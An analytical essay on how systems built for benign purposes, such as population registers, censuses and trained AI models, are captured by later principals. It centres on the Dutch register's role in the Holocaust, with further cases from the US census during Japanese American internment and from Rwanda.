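# How capabilities built for benign purposes are captured by later principals with different goals

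## What does it mean for a capability to be captured?

Public bodies and companies build systems for particular jobs, such as paying pensions, recording births or answering questions in a chat window. These systems often outlast the arrangements that produced them. When a government falls, a company changes hands, a court issues an order or files leak, someone who had no part in building a system may end up deciding what it is for. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how population data has served human rights abuses, lists ten cases of misuse or attempted misuse. One is the Dutch population register, which was used for municipal administration in peacetime. Under German occupation, the head of the registration office adapted it into special registers of Jews and Roma. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar worry, because one trained model can do many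 jobs for whoever controls it.

Suppose a town pays a pension to every resident over seventy. To deliver the money, the council keeps a register of each resident's name, date of birth and current address. It also records each person's congregation, because the congregations carry the money to people who cannot leave home.

The *capability* is the holder's ability to use the register to find any resident, or every resident of a certain description, at home this week. The *principal* is the person or body with the power to direct the system's use, here the council. The clerk who keeps the files is not the principal, though the clerk's cooperation may matter a great deal. The *mandate* is the purpose for which the council authorised the register and the residents accepted it, here paying pensions.

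A system is *captured* when a later principal uses it for goals that its mandate excluded or that its builders would have refused. Suppose a new council is hostile to one of the congregations and asks the clerk for the addresses of that congregation's members in order to expel them from the town. The council can find them this way because the register still works exactly as it did before.

The definition has two parts because mandates are seldom complete. A pension ordinance would not forbid expulsions, because its drafters would not have thought of them. Asking what the builders would have refused fills the gap, but this test is weaker because it requires a guess about people who may have disagreed with each other or changed their minds once the new principal was paying their salaries.

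Many new uses fall outside the definition. If the council used the register to find frail people during a flood, it would be going beyond pensions, but the builders would presumably have approved. The later goal also doesn't have to be worse than the original one. Seltzer and Anderson point out that population data has supplied evidence for prosecuting human rights abuses. If persecutors kept a file for their own ends and prosecutors later used it against them, that would fit the definition of capture too.

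Capture also differs from plain misapplication. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) defines "improper usage" as using a model for a purpose outside its original design. The concern is that people who do not understand a model's data and design will get unexpected behaviour from it. In a capture, the new principal may understand the system very well and get the behaviour it wants.

Systems designed for oppression are not cases of capture. The Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) required the Director of Census to classify everyone on a new national register as white, coloured or native. Racial classification was the register's original purpose, so no later principal had to capture it. Rules that hold such a system to its original purpose would preserve the harm.

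### Four routes

A system can come to serve goals it was not built for through drift, succession, compulsion or copying. These routes differ in who holds the system afterwards and whether the original holder has any say.

Drift happens when the same principal starts using a capability for new purposes. The council that pays the pensions starts to use the register to allot school places, then to chase unpaid fines, then to check who is really living with whom. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents in China, warns that an authority able to trace agents in cases of serious crime may come to trace them for administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Requiring a legal order helps only while the list of admissible orders stays short, and the proposal acknowledges that no technical protocol can keep it short. *Crisis Governance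 at the Joints* (2026) describes drift in the monitoring of people who supervise swarms of machines in emergencies. Sensors monitor them for fatigue so that the software can take over some tasks, but the readings can later be used in decisions on promotion or fitness for duty. Consent offers little protection against this in a hierarchical organisation.

Both are forecasts about new technologies, not records of what happened. Drift alone is not strictly capture, because no later principal has appeared. It is still a route to capture because each new use tends to add something to the system, such as another field, a link to another database, or a habit of answering requests, and whoever takes over next inherits these additions.

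In a succession, a new principal replaces the old one through election, coup, occupation, merger or sale. The register and the clerk who keeps it may stay where they are. The transfer is often lawful, and the new council has the same right to the files as the old one had. The old council's promises about the register then hold only if the new council chooses to honour them or an outside body can enforce them.

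Under compulsion, the council remains in office and keeps the register, but a ministry or a court orders it to run a search or hand over names. The ministry or court is then the principal for that task, even if it never touches the files. Unlike after a succession, the council can still contest the order, comply slowly or warn the residents, though the risk of doing so depends on the circumstances.

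Finally, copying a capability leaves it with two holders instead of one. A thief, a departing employee, or a neighbouring authority that received the file for good reasons now has its own register, and the council's rules do not apply to that copy unless a law or contract extends them. The council still uses the original to pay pensions. It may never learn of the copy and has no practical way to recall it, although a copied address register becomes less useful as people move.

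Real cases can combine these routes. The hostile council in the example gained control by succession, but it could identify a congregation only because someone had earlier added a field with good intentions.

### Function creep, and an objection to the idea

Drift is usually called *function creep*, a loose term that appears in hundreds of publications a year. The legal scholar Koops reported in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. The paper defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

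In this definition, "proper activity" refers to what the system is supposed to do, which is a matter of norms as well as engineering. "Transformative" means a change in kind. Using the pension register to catch fraudsters is a different activity from paying pensions, even if the searches look similar on the clerk's screen. "Imperceptibly" means that the change passes for more of the same. This makes it contestable, because a debate that should have taken place did not. In a longer abstract of the same paper, Koops uses this missing debate to distinguish function creep from innovation, which also gives systems new functions. A new function is creep when people have not sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that calls for discussion.

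*Function creep and privacy*, from the Dutch research centre on justice, gives a plainer definition that covers both new functions and the linking of systems built for different functions. Including linking is useful because two registers that are harmless separately can stop being harmless when an official joins them.

Much capture is not function creep by Koops's definition, because people notice it, as when an occupying army takes over a town hall. The distinction matters for remedies. Regular review and open argument can expose a change that has gone unnoticed, but they do much less against a principal who has announced the new purpose and has soldiers to carry it out.

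Kornweitz raises a more basic objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Kornweitz argues that talk of function creep treats repurposing as an exception, when algorithmic systems are normally "built to be repurposed". A model that reliably picks out tents in satellite images can be used to estimate how many people live in a refugee camp or, equally well, to find the camp for an attacker, and its accuracy score does not tie it to either use. On this view, calling the unwanted use "creep" suggests that the designers briefly lost control over the system's functions, when they never had it. The term also hides the question of who got to decide what the proper purpose was. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, had already called the phenomenon "an inherent feature of innovation", while warning of the risks to privacy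 and data quality.

Kornweitz's main case is the World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency, which keeps a database of aid recipients' biometric records. When the agency announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to the intelligence services, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were passing information to the United States and punish them. According to the agency, Palantir had no access to the personal data. The workers were in danger because people could imagine the database being used for intelligence, even though its function had not changed and no data had moved.

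The objection is right that a register or a model should be expected to have many uses, and a safeguard that relies on its having only one will probably fail. But this does not make all uses equally legitimate. Finding pensioners in a flood and finding a congregation for expulsion require the same capability, and they differ in what the residents agreed to. A mandate depends on people's agreements, so it can be incomplete, or reflect only the wishes of those who had a voice when the town adopted it. The Syrian case is not capture as defined above, because no later principal used the capability. It still shows that the prospect of capture can itself do harm, and that a system's keepers have to consider who might plausibly gain control of it as well as who already has.

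### Registers, censuses and levels of detail

How much a new principal gains from population data depends on the kind of data. In a census, officials ask everyone the same questions as of a fixed date, and the answers start to go out of date the next day. A *population register* is a continuously updated official record of each resident. The UN Statistics Division's *Population registers* quotes a 1969 definition based on "continuous recording" of selected information about every member of the resident population. The register receives notices of births, deaths, marriages and moves as they occur, so it can supply a person's current address when an old census has only a former one. It need not be a single file, since a country can create a national register by linking local ones.

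The basic entries in an ordinary national register are date and place of birth, sex, citizenship and marital status. Links to other records can add language, ethnicity, education and occupation. The Statistics Division describes the register's primary function as administrative, in particular planning, budgeting and taxation, and lists further uses that include school admissions, military service and "police and court reference". Such a register therefore has a much wider mandate than the invented town's, and a later principal who wants it for police work may be able to claim that police work was always part of its purpose.

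Censuses and registers both yield data at several levels of detail, which Seltzer and Anderson distinguish by how someone could use the data in the field.

- *Macrodata* are totals for large units such as countries, provinces or sizeable cities. Statistical offices publish them routinely. They are useful for policy and propaganda, but usually of limited value in carrying out an operation against a group.
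- *Mesodata* are totals for areas so small that they can guide action on the ground. The dividing line depends on where the target group lives and what the user intends. A count for one small village may be enough, while a count for a large city would need breaking down by ward or even by block.
- *Microdata* are records of identifiable individuals. Seltzer and Anderson speak of "unprotected microdata" where a name and address, or an identity number, appears together with information that marks the person as a member of a vulnerable group.

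They add a category for the statistical office's staff, services and expertise, which a new principal may need to make sense of the data.

Mesodata contain no names, so their usefulness for targeting people is easy to underrate. Suppose the town's clerk refuses to release the register but publishes a table of congregations by street, and the table shows that nine of the eleven households in one lane belong to the congregation that the new council wants gone. The council hardly needs the register to find those households. Legal protection usually concentrates on identifiable microdata, as Seltzer and Anderson note, so publishing such a table may be lawful.

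### Terms for AI models

Someone who takes over an AI model gains an ability to produce answers rather than a set of entries about people. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a research project in philosophy and law, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give an example close to the pension register. Medical researchers train a model to detect depression from recordings of speech by psychiatric patients, who volunteer because they want diagnosis to improve. Someone else could then reuse a model like this, and in the project's 2024 paper Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier name insurance risk scoring and the automated screening of job applicants as potentially harmful contexts. They propose extending purpose limitation, the legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one, to the trained model itself.

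A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Under *hosted access*, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers send requests to the model there. The developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the service. An *open-weight release* publishes the weights for anyone to download. If the hospital in the example offered its model through hosted access, an insurer would have to ask for it, but after an open-weight release the insurer could download a copy without asking.

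Formal definitions of a model include little about its purpose. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, cites an international standard that defines a machine learning model as one that generates inferences or predictions from input data. That definition would cover the depression detector whether a clinic or an insurer uses it. Any narrower purpose has to be specified separately, and developers commonly try to do this through use restrictions, which are rules that forbid certain uses.

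A *usage policy* is the developer's written restriction on what customers may do with the model, usually in a contract or licence. It depends on someone being willing and able to enforce it. Open weights can also come with a usage policy. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces the documentation of an openly released language model, which lists disinformation, harassment and "unconsented surveillance" as misuse and refers users to the restrictions in the model's licence. With *trained refusals*, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. This restriction is in the weights, so it operates even when nobody is reading the conversation, but it depends on the weights staying as the developer left them.

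## How did the Dutch population register come to serve deportation, and how much did it matter?

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers under national rules since 1850. They first used bound address books, then loose cards for each family, and from 1938 a separate card for each person. Residents had to report changes of address and marital status, and a national Inspectorate of Population Registers supervised the work. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, director-general of the Central Bureau of Statistics and a former head of the registration office, reported on the progress of the new system, which was to follow each person "from cradle to grave". According to Seltzer and Anderson, Methorst expected it to simplify municipal administration and help social research.

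Two years later Germany occupied the country. Of the roughly 140,000 people whom the Nazis classed as "full" Jews in 1941, 27% survived the occupation, according to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006). In Belgium 60% of about 66,000 Jews survived, and in France 75% of about 320,000. Antisemitism had been comparatively weak in the Netherlands, so historians have looked for other reasons why so many Dutch Jews died, and the register has long been one of the main candidates.

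### From personal cards to deportation lists

By July 1940 German officials wanted a list naming every Jew in the country. They first planned to extract it from the municipal registers, which would have required no cooperation from Jews. J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of the registration office, advised against this. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes 2009), a study of how much the registration of Jews mattered, gives his two objections. The cards recorded only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, while the German racial rules depended on the number of Jewish grandparents, and tracing everyone's descent through older records would take years. Lentz also thought the German security police lacked the expertise to maintain such a register.

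The occupiers therefore made people register themselves. A decree of January 1941 ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to the mayor and fill in a form, under rules that Lentz drafted. A person counted as a full Jew with three Jewish grandparents, or with two and either a Jewish spouse or membership in a congregation. Croes puts the number who registered at 160,820, of whom the Germans classed 140,001 as Jewish. Other counts differ slightly, such as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's total of 159,806.

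Hardly anyone seems to have refused to register. Few people in early 1941 could have foreseen the death camps. Tammes notes that many also assumed the authorities could easily find the same facts in public records or in the congregations' registers. The old entry for religion thus encouraged people to comply even if no official ever looked it up.

Lentz's office was strict about the forms, sending corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted any. It counted the results on a rented Hollerith punched-card machine. Local officials compared each form with the person's card in the population register, marked the card with a "J" and attached a clip so that a clerk could find it quickly. From the summer of 1941, residents aged 15 and over also had to carry an identity card, which Lentz had designed to be hard to forge. Jews' identity cards also carried a "J". Seltzer and Anderson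 judge that the Roma, whom Lentz registered separately, fared if anything worse than the Jews.

The Inspectorate then used the forms to make a central card file of Jews in two copies. One went to the Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung ("Central Office for Jewish Emigration"), the German agency that chose whom to send to the transit camp at Westerbork. Typists from the Jewish Council, which represented the Jewish population under the occupation, helped prepare the file, but the work still took months.

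The security police did not want to wait, so from January 1941 they told municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists of Jewish residents. They demanded new lists in 1942 because people had moved since filling in the forms. In June of that year most provinces received instructions to supply five copies of an alphabetical list in German, with exact addresses, before 15 July, the day the first deportation train left Westerbork. Most Jews received a summons at the address on file, or the police came to fetch them there.

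| Record | Did it exist before the occupation? | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal card in the municipal register | Yes | Current address, family details and congregation |
| Registration form | No, new in 1941 | Number of Jewish grandparents |
| "J" and clip on the personal card | No, added to existing cards | A quick way to pick out Jewish residents |
| Identity card | No, new in 1941 | A means of checking people away from home |
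| Central card file | No, compiled from the forms in 1941 | A national file for the deportation agency |
| Municipal lists of Jews | No, mostly compiled in 1941 and 1942 | Addresses that were up to date |

The occupiers had to collect a lot of new information, because the pre-war register could not have shown who counted as a Jew under their rules. Seltzer and Anderson's statement that Lentz adapted the existing register is true for the organisation as a whole, but it leaves this out. The register did provide current addresses, a way of checking the forms and a staff used to keeping such records. The occupiers also tightened it from October 1941, when Jews began to need a German permit to move house and mayors had to report anyone who moved without one.

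### The argument that registration was a main cause

In an essay from the late 1980s that Croes summarises, the historian Hans Blom compared the occupied countries of western Europe and saw several disadvantages for Jews in the Netherlands. The country had a civilian German administration in which committed Nazis were strong, whereas the military authorities in Belgium and France were less willing to take part in the persecution. The Netherlands was also crowded, had few forests to hide in, and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea.

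But Blom put the most weight on the thoroughness of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its almost complete population register and its identity cards. He argued that Belgians and French people had more of a tradition of evading the authorities, so their registers were less efficient. The British historian Bob Moore later took a similar view in *Victims and Survivors* (1997), which treats population registration as the main way Dutch officials assisted the Germans.

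The mechanism is plausible. The register made the summonses possible. Ignoring one was dangerous because of the identity card, and it meant leaving the registered address and finding a place to stay, food and false papers, which were all hard to get in 1942.

Seltzer and Anderson also call the role of registration critical. They cite Moore and the German commissioner for administration and justice in the Netherlands, who stressed its importance in September 1941. He did so ten months before the deportations began, so his remark is better evidence of what the occupiers expected from the system than of what it achieved. The resistance members who attacked the Amsterdam registry in 1943 evidently feared the system.

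The comparison between countries is weaker evidence that the Dutch register mattered than it looks, because Belgium and France also registered their Jews. Tammes found that every Belgian municipality cooperated. Antwerp took on forty extra staff and copied each day's changes from the population register to its register of Jews. Tammes thinks the Belgian records may have been slightly less accurate than the Dutch ones, but not enough to explain the large difference in survival. The French records had more gaps. For example, the form asked only married people for their address, and a Vichy official suspected that about a tenth of Jews had not registered.

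Registration seems to have differed between Belgian cities. About 35% of Antwerp's Jews survived, compared with 63% in Brussels. The historian Lieven Saerens gives Antwerp's earlier registration of foreign Jews as one of the reasons. The gap is what one would expect if thorough registration led to more deaths, but the Antwerp police were also more willing than those in Brussels to help with arrests, and two cities are not enough to separate the two effects.

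Tammes compared 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. Where officials registered Jews before deporting them, the share killed ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, in the part of Greece under Bulgarian control. In four cases nobody registered them. More than 90% of Jews survived in one of these, Denmark, but at least 90% died in each of the other three. Across all 21, the death rate was somewhat higher where there was less registration, though chance could easily explain the trend.

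These figures disprove some historians' claim that the Nazis could not have murdered the Jews without registering them. In much of eastern Europe, German units shot people in or near their home towns, and local police or neighbours pointed out the victims. The figures are much weaker evidence about the Netherlands, where the Germans summoned Jews or collected them from their homes and deported them by train. An agency that has to fill a train every week may depend heavily on a list of addresses, even if a killing squad with willing informers has little use for one.

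### Differences between Dutch towns

In their joint doctoral research, Croes and Peter Tammes asked why survival varied within the Netherlands. Many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they made for the Germans in 1941 and 1942. Croes and Tammes compared these lists with *In Memoriam*, a book listing the dead, matching people by date of birth and the first two letters of their names. They counted anyone they could not find in the book as a survivor.

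They could do this for 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish residents, covering 126,619 people. The method gives a survival rate of 29.6%, slightly above the accepted national figure of 27.1%, probably because a misspelled name or a wrong date could cause a victim to be counted as a survivor.

Survival rates varied widely. They were 20% in the province of Drenthe and 22% in Groningen, but 51% in Utrecht and 56% in Zeeland, although the Zeeland lists contained only 174 people. Croes reports in *De zesde fase* that the average across municipalities, counting each one equally, was 50%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The standard deviation exaggerates the variation, because the survival rate in a village with one Jewish resident can only be zero or 100%. But larger communities also differed greatly. In Winschoten, 12% of 430 Jews survived, compared with 52% of 1,264 in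 Enschede.

To look for causes, Croes and Tammes took the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish residents and ran a multilevel analysis. This is a statistical method that estimates the effects of individual, municipal and regional factors together. At the municipal level, five things went with survival:

- Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German, as measured by dismissals after the war.
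- It was lower where the religious communities kept more apart from each other.
- It was higher where more of the population was Catholic.
- It was higher where more of the Jews had converted to Christianity. Converts were themselves more likely to survive, and Croes thinks they also put other Jews in touch with Christians who could help.
- It was lower where deportations began later, which nobody expected and Croes could not readily explain.

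The evidence did not support some popular explanations. Neither a pro-German mayor nor the local vote for the Dutch Nazi party in 1939 made a significant difference to survival. Blom and Moore had suggested that Dutch deference to authority helped the Germans. Croes and Tammes measured deference by how faithfully Christians voted for the parties their clergy recommended. In the one comparison that gave a significant result, more deference went with more survivors. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because voting as clergy advise is a rough measure of willingness to obey an occupier.

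Croes suspects that the hunt for people in hiding explains more than historians have recognised. At least 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands, and at least 12,000 of them were caught. In Belgium, about as many hid and at most 8,240 were caught. A registered address was of limited use in finding someone who had left it, so the hunt depended more on police effort, informers and bounty hunters.

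The evidence from the seven security police districts is hard to interpret, however. Survival was lower in the district with the most aggressive bureau than in the districts with moderately aggressive bureaus, but it did not differ significantly from survival in the districts with the least aggressive bureaus.

### What a uniform register can explain

All municipalities registered their Jews in the same way, yet survival varied widely from one municipality to another. Croes concludes that the almost complete registration cannot explain the low survival rate for the country as a whole.

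Dutch municipalities seem to have cooperated with the registration. Tammes read the surviving correspondence between mayors and Lentz and found no municipality that sabotaged or disrupted it. Mayors corrected faulty forms quickly. Officials in Zeeland began making lists in June 1940, before any decree, but Zeeland had the highest survival rate of any province.

Being on the register therefore did not by itself doom anyone, but the register could still have affected the national total. Suppose that without any lists 70% of Jews would have survived in one town and 40% in another, and that the lists reduced survival by 20 percentage points in both. The actual rates would then be 50% and 20%. The difference between the towns is 30 points with or without the lists, so comparing them cannot reveal the lists' effect. In a regression across towns, an effect that is the same everywhere becomes part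 of the constant term. Estimating it would require comparable places with worse registers or none.

In *Geschiedenis, sociale wetenschappen, bezettingstijd en jodenvervolging*, a review of Croes and Tammes's book, Blom praised the research but complained that it played down national factors without good reason. Blom wrote that local research is no less valuable if national factors also matter, and noted that Croes and Tammes saw no objection in principle to adding countries to their model as a further level. That would be the right kind of analysis for this question, provided it included enough countries and measured how good their registers were.

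Croes replied by asking what caused the local variation if the registers were so important. Croes argued that national policy could explain that variation only if the German leadership had ordered harsher persecution in some towns than in others, and no such order is known. This is a fair answer about differences between towns, but it does not settle what lowered survival in all of them.

A uniform register could even have made local differences in survival larger, because the same list of addresses is more dangerous when the police are willing to visit every one. Tammes gives an example from Amsterdam, where officials had drawn up a map of the Jewish neighbourhoods. Tammes writes that the map was so deadly because the police, who had the addresses and a collaborating chief, fetched thousands of Jews from their homes in the evenings. Survival was lower in towns with more pro-German police,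 which fits this account but would also be expected if the police did most of their damage without lists.

Tammes concludes that the comparisons provide no evidence that registration helped the Germans deport and murder Jews. But earlier in the same article, Tammes writes that the high Dutch death rate seems partly due to registration, because the marked cards and current addresses made people quick to trace. The two statements are compatible if the conclusion is only about what such comparisons can detect.

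Tammes also describes a case in which the records may have contributed more directly to deaths. In 1941, 18,886 people classed as Jews stated that they were married to non-Jews. Jews in mixed marriages were later exempt from deportation, at least for a time, but the Inspectorate thought the number was too high. In September 1942 the occupiers made everyone who claimed the exemption declare the marriage again, and by the end of November only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that without the earlier count, the Germans might not have noticed the problem, and thousands more Jews might have qualified. Some of the original claims were mistakes, since many people had misunderstood the questions, and not everyone with a valid claim would have survived.

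Registration most likely made the deportations faster and more complete, and so probably lowered survival across the country, though nobody has shown by how much. The evidence does not support calling it the main reason survival differed from that in Belgium, which also had a thorough register.

### Who survived among those on the lists

If registration was dangerous, people who avoided it should have survived more often. Jewish refugees from Germany and other countries had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration.

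Croes, by contrast, found no apparent difference in survival nationwide between Jews of German and Dutch nationality. German Jews survived at higher rates in Amsterdam, and Jews of other foreign nationalities survived at higher rates overall.

Later work supports Seltzer and Anderson's claim that the refugees survived at a higher rate, but not their explanation for it. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, traced 76,916 Jews from a registration list that Amsterdam officials had made in the spring of 1941. Between 74% and 75% of them died. After allowing for differences in age, class, religion and other characteristics, Tammes found that the odds of survival were about 1.6 times as high for people born abroad as for people born in the Netherlands. In addition to this difference by birthplace, German nationals had slightly better odds than Dutch nationals. An earlier national study by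 Tammes also found that immigrants survived more often, especially in Amsterdam.

Everyone in the Amsterdam study was on the list, so avoiding registration cannot explain why the immigrants did better. Some refugees may have stayed off the lists, and the study would not include them. But the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum counts some 25,000 refugees from the German Reich among those who registered, which does not suggest that many avoided it.

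Other reasons are also plausible. People who had fled Germany had a better idea of what the Nazis intended and may have been quicker to hide. German Jews also held influential positions on the Jewish Council and in the Westerbork administration, where they could obtain exemptions or delays for themselves and their relatives.

The Amsterdam data also show that the chances of survival differed widely among people whom the authorities had registered in the same way. Tammes calculated survival rates for people who differed in only one respect. In the comparison group, Dutch-born women aged 15 to 30 who had no job and belonged to the main Jewish congregation, 24% would have survived. For otherwise similar people, the rate was 63% for those married to a non-Jew, 66% for converts to Christianity, 37% for senior managers and professionals, and 13% for unskilled workers.

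Part of this reflects German policy, which exempted Jews in mixed marriages. Much of the rest probably reflects who had the money and the non-Jewish friends or relatives that hiding required. The figures for survivors are less certain than those for the dead, because Tammes counted everyone missing from the lists of victims as a survivor and could match only about a sixth of them to post-war lists of survivors.

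*Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, by the sociologist Robert Braun, analysed data on 93% of all Dutch Jews and found that those who lived closer to a church of the local religious minority were more likely to escape deportation. In mainly Protestant areas, for example, it helped to live near a Catholic church. Braun offers two explanations in a later book, *Protectors of Pluralism*. Minority communities were more closed, so they could run secret rescue networks with less risk of betrayal. Their leaders also depended on tolerance for their own survival, which made them more likely to sympathise with others under attack.

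The book opens by comparing two neighbouring towns. In Almelo, where two Catholic chaplains organised hiding places, 42% of Jews survived. In Borne, where no such Catholic network emerged, 22% did. Croes gives a similar rate for Almelo but 34% for Borne, where the list contained only 95 people. On those figures, about nine more people would have survived in Borne if its rate had matched Almelo's, so the pair is a less striking illustration than the book's figures suggest. Braun's general finding does not depend on this comparison, because it rests on the national data.

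Braun's result may also help explain why Croes and Tammes found higher survival in towns with more Catholics, if many of those Catholics were local minorities. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Catholics were the majority in the south, where survival was also fairly high.

### What happened to the records after the war

At the end of April 1946, the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in the personal cards marked with a "J" for destruction. Unmarked cards replaced them. Croes suspects that the government did not want incriminating material in the archives.

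The original registration forms are mostly gone too, but historians disagree about how. Croes writes that they were destroyed after the liberation, while Tammes attributes the loss of most of them to a British air raid on the Inspectorate's building in April 1944. The municipal lists largely escaped destruction because local officials had kept copies for their own files. Croes and Tammes could later study survival town by town only because of these lists.

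The new cards omitted descent. According to Tammes, the corrected registers no longer show which people had three or four Jewish grandparents but had left Judaism. Dutch municipalities had recorded religion before the occupation, and they continued to do so until 1994, when a computerised system replaced the personal cards.

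## What happened to registers and identity systems elsewhere?

A foreign occupier took control of the Dutch register. In the United States, which had no invasion or change of government, population data helped the army remove a minority from their homes during the same war. Persecutors also used registers in Rwanda, and may have done so in Afghanistan. The government of Bangladesh gave refugees' details to the state they had fled. The evidence about what the data contributed is much better for some of these cases than for others.

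### The United States census

In 1942 the US Army forced more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their West Coast homes into inland camps. The Census Bureau helped the army find them. Margo Anderson and William Seltzer, who also wrote *The Dark Side of Numbers*, did much of the archival research on the bureau's role.

A 1929 law restricted people's census answers to statistical purposes. Only sworn census employees could see individual returns, and nobody could use them "to the detriment of the person or persons" they described. *Discussion* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2006), a commentary on the ethics of official statistics, quotes the law. The Census Bureau applied it strictly at first. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) reports that the Attorney General confirmed in 1930 that the bureau could refuse to give another federal agency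 a list of women living in Rochester, New York.

Pressure to relax the law began before the war. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies drafted an amendment that would have opened individual returns to them. The FBI had complained about repeated refusals, including one in a case involving a Japanese American. The census director, William Lane Austin, opposed the draft, and the administration dropped it early in 1940, partly because it feared that people would stop answering the census.

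The administration forced Austin to retire in early 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, took up the idea within days, but Capt's bill stalled in the House of Representatives. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December, Capt proposed an executive order to get around the law. When that failed, he arranged for an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, a package of emergency measures that became law on 27 March 1942.

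Section 1402 of the act allowed the Secretary of Commerce, whose department included the Census Bureau, to give any of the department's records to any government agency. The head of the agency had to request them in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". By the time the act passed, the bureau's own director was leading the campaign to lift the protection, so no outside power had to overcome the bureau's resistance. The section remained in force until 1947.

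The army mostly received counts, which didn't require the new law. The bureau issued its first special tables on Japanese Americans two days after Pearl Harbor. Seltzer and Anderson report that in January 1942 it supplied counts for census tracts, which are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people. It also provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

In late February the bureau posted Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to San Francisco to help with the removal. He obtained a duplicate set of punched cards on Japanese Americans, which let staff tabulate figures faster than the normal census schedule allowed. On 21 March, six days before the War Powers Act became law, Capt telegraphed Dedrick to use any available information without "being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

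Kenneth Prewitt, who headed the Census Bureau from 1998 to 2001, explained in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the census counts identified nobody but showed the army which blocks to go to. The government's report on the removal of Japanese Americans called the 1940 census the most important single source of information.

Still, the government could probably have found most of these neighbourhoods without the census. *Before Pearl Harbor* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2023) quotes a note that John Franklin Carter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, wrote three weeks before the attack. Carter wanted census figures on people of Japanese descent "right down to counties" because each district was already compiling its own, which took a great deal of work and would only duplicate what the census had. This suggests that the census saved the authorities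 time and gave them better figures. The census had little to do with the decision to remove people, which the director of the FBI and an experienced naval intelligence officer both thought unnecessary.

The evidence for the counts and for Dedrick's role is strong, and the bureau apologised for them in 2000. Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that no definitive evidence had emerged that the bureau also handed over names, and in 2006 that the question was still unresolved. In 2007 they found such evidence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk.

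Scientific American's *Confirmed* (2007) describes documents in which the Treasury Secretary, who oversaw the Secret Service, asked the Census Bureau on 4 August 1943 for the name and location of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau complied within seven days. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* (2007). The Secret Service wanted it for an investigation into threats against the president. A man on his way to an internment camp had said that someone should have the "guts" to kill Roosevelt, but that was 17 months before the request, by which time he was in hospital with schizophrenia.

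The disclosure was legal under section 1402 and had nothing to do with the removal from the West Coast, which was over by then. The documents do not show the bureau disclosing Japanese Americans' names anywhere else. Seltzer thought the quick reply pointed to a well-established procedure, but speed by itself is weak evidence, since 79 names in one city is a small job.

There are two better reasons to suspect that the bureau disclosed more. First, Anderson and Seltzer found that agencies made at least 31 requests for confidential business data in the first 14 weeks after the president issued rules for using section 1402, so such requests did become routine. Second, Kincannon (2009), who directed the bureau from 2002 to 2008, complained in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* that the pair were hinting at a cover-up, but added in a footnote that two lists of the bureau's war work from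 December 1942 include disclosures of individual records, on people as well as businesses. He does not say who the people were. Nobody has yet shown that the army received names from the census for the removal itself.

Congress has since closed most of the legal routes to individual census answers. Anderson (2022) dates the main change to 1976 in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*. Aggregate counts remain easier to obtain. In the early 2000s the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by postal code. The bureau defended this by saying the figures were already public.

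### Rwanda

In the 1930s, the Belgian administration of Rwanda used a population register to fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi, categories that had been rather fluid. The register helped the administration favour the Tutsi, which it did on pseudoscientific racial grounds. Kwibuka, a Rwandan genocide commemoration website, describes the identity cards Belgium introduced as a means of controlling the population.

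Rwanda's register was therefore discriminatory from the start, like South Africa's, but it originally favoured the Tutsi, whom it later exposed. Belgium switched its support to the Hutu in 1959, and Rwanda became independent in 1962. The register and its entry for ethnicity survived both changes. Piton's *Papers to Ward Off the Threat* (2021), a study of the cards, argues that the new republic kept the categories because they allowed it to control the Tutsi's place in society and politics. When extremists took over the government in April 1994 and organised the genocide of the Tutsi, the whole system was available to them.

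The system had two parts, which could help killers in different ways. Every adult carried a card that stated the holder's ethnicity, and each commune, the local unit of government, kept a register. According to Seltzer and Anderson, the communes sent the prefecture and the capital monthly reports on the number of residents of each ethnicity, along with monthly lists of births, deaths, marriages and moves, and a yearly list of the population, all of which gave ethnicity.

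The cards were most useful at roadblocks, where the killers met people they did not know. In *Death and Identity in Rwanda*, the journalist Richard Dowden describes two cards found at a roadblock in 1994. One belonged to a 20-year-old Hutu man and the other to a 39-year-old Tutsi man, whose photograph is stained with blood.

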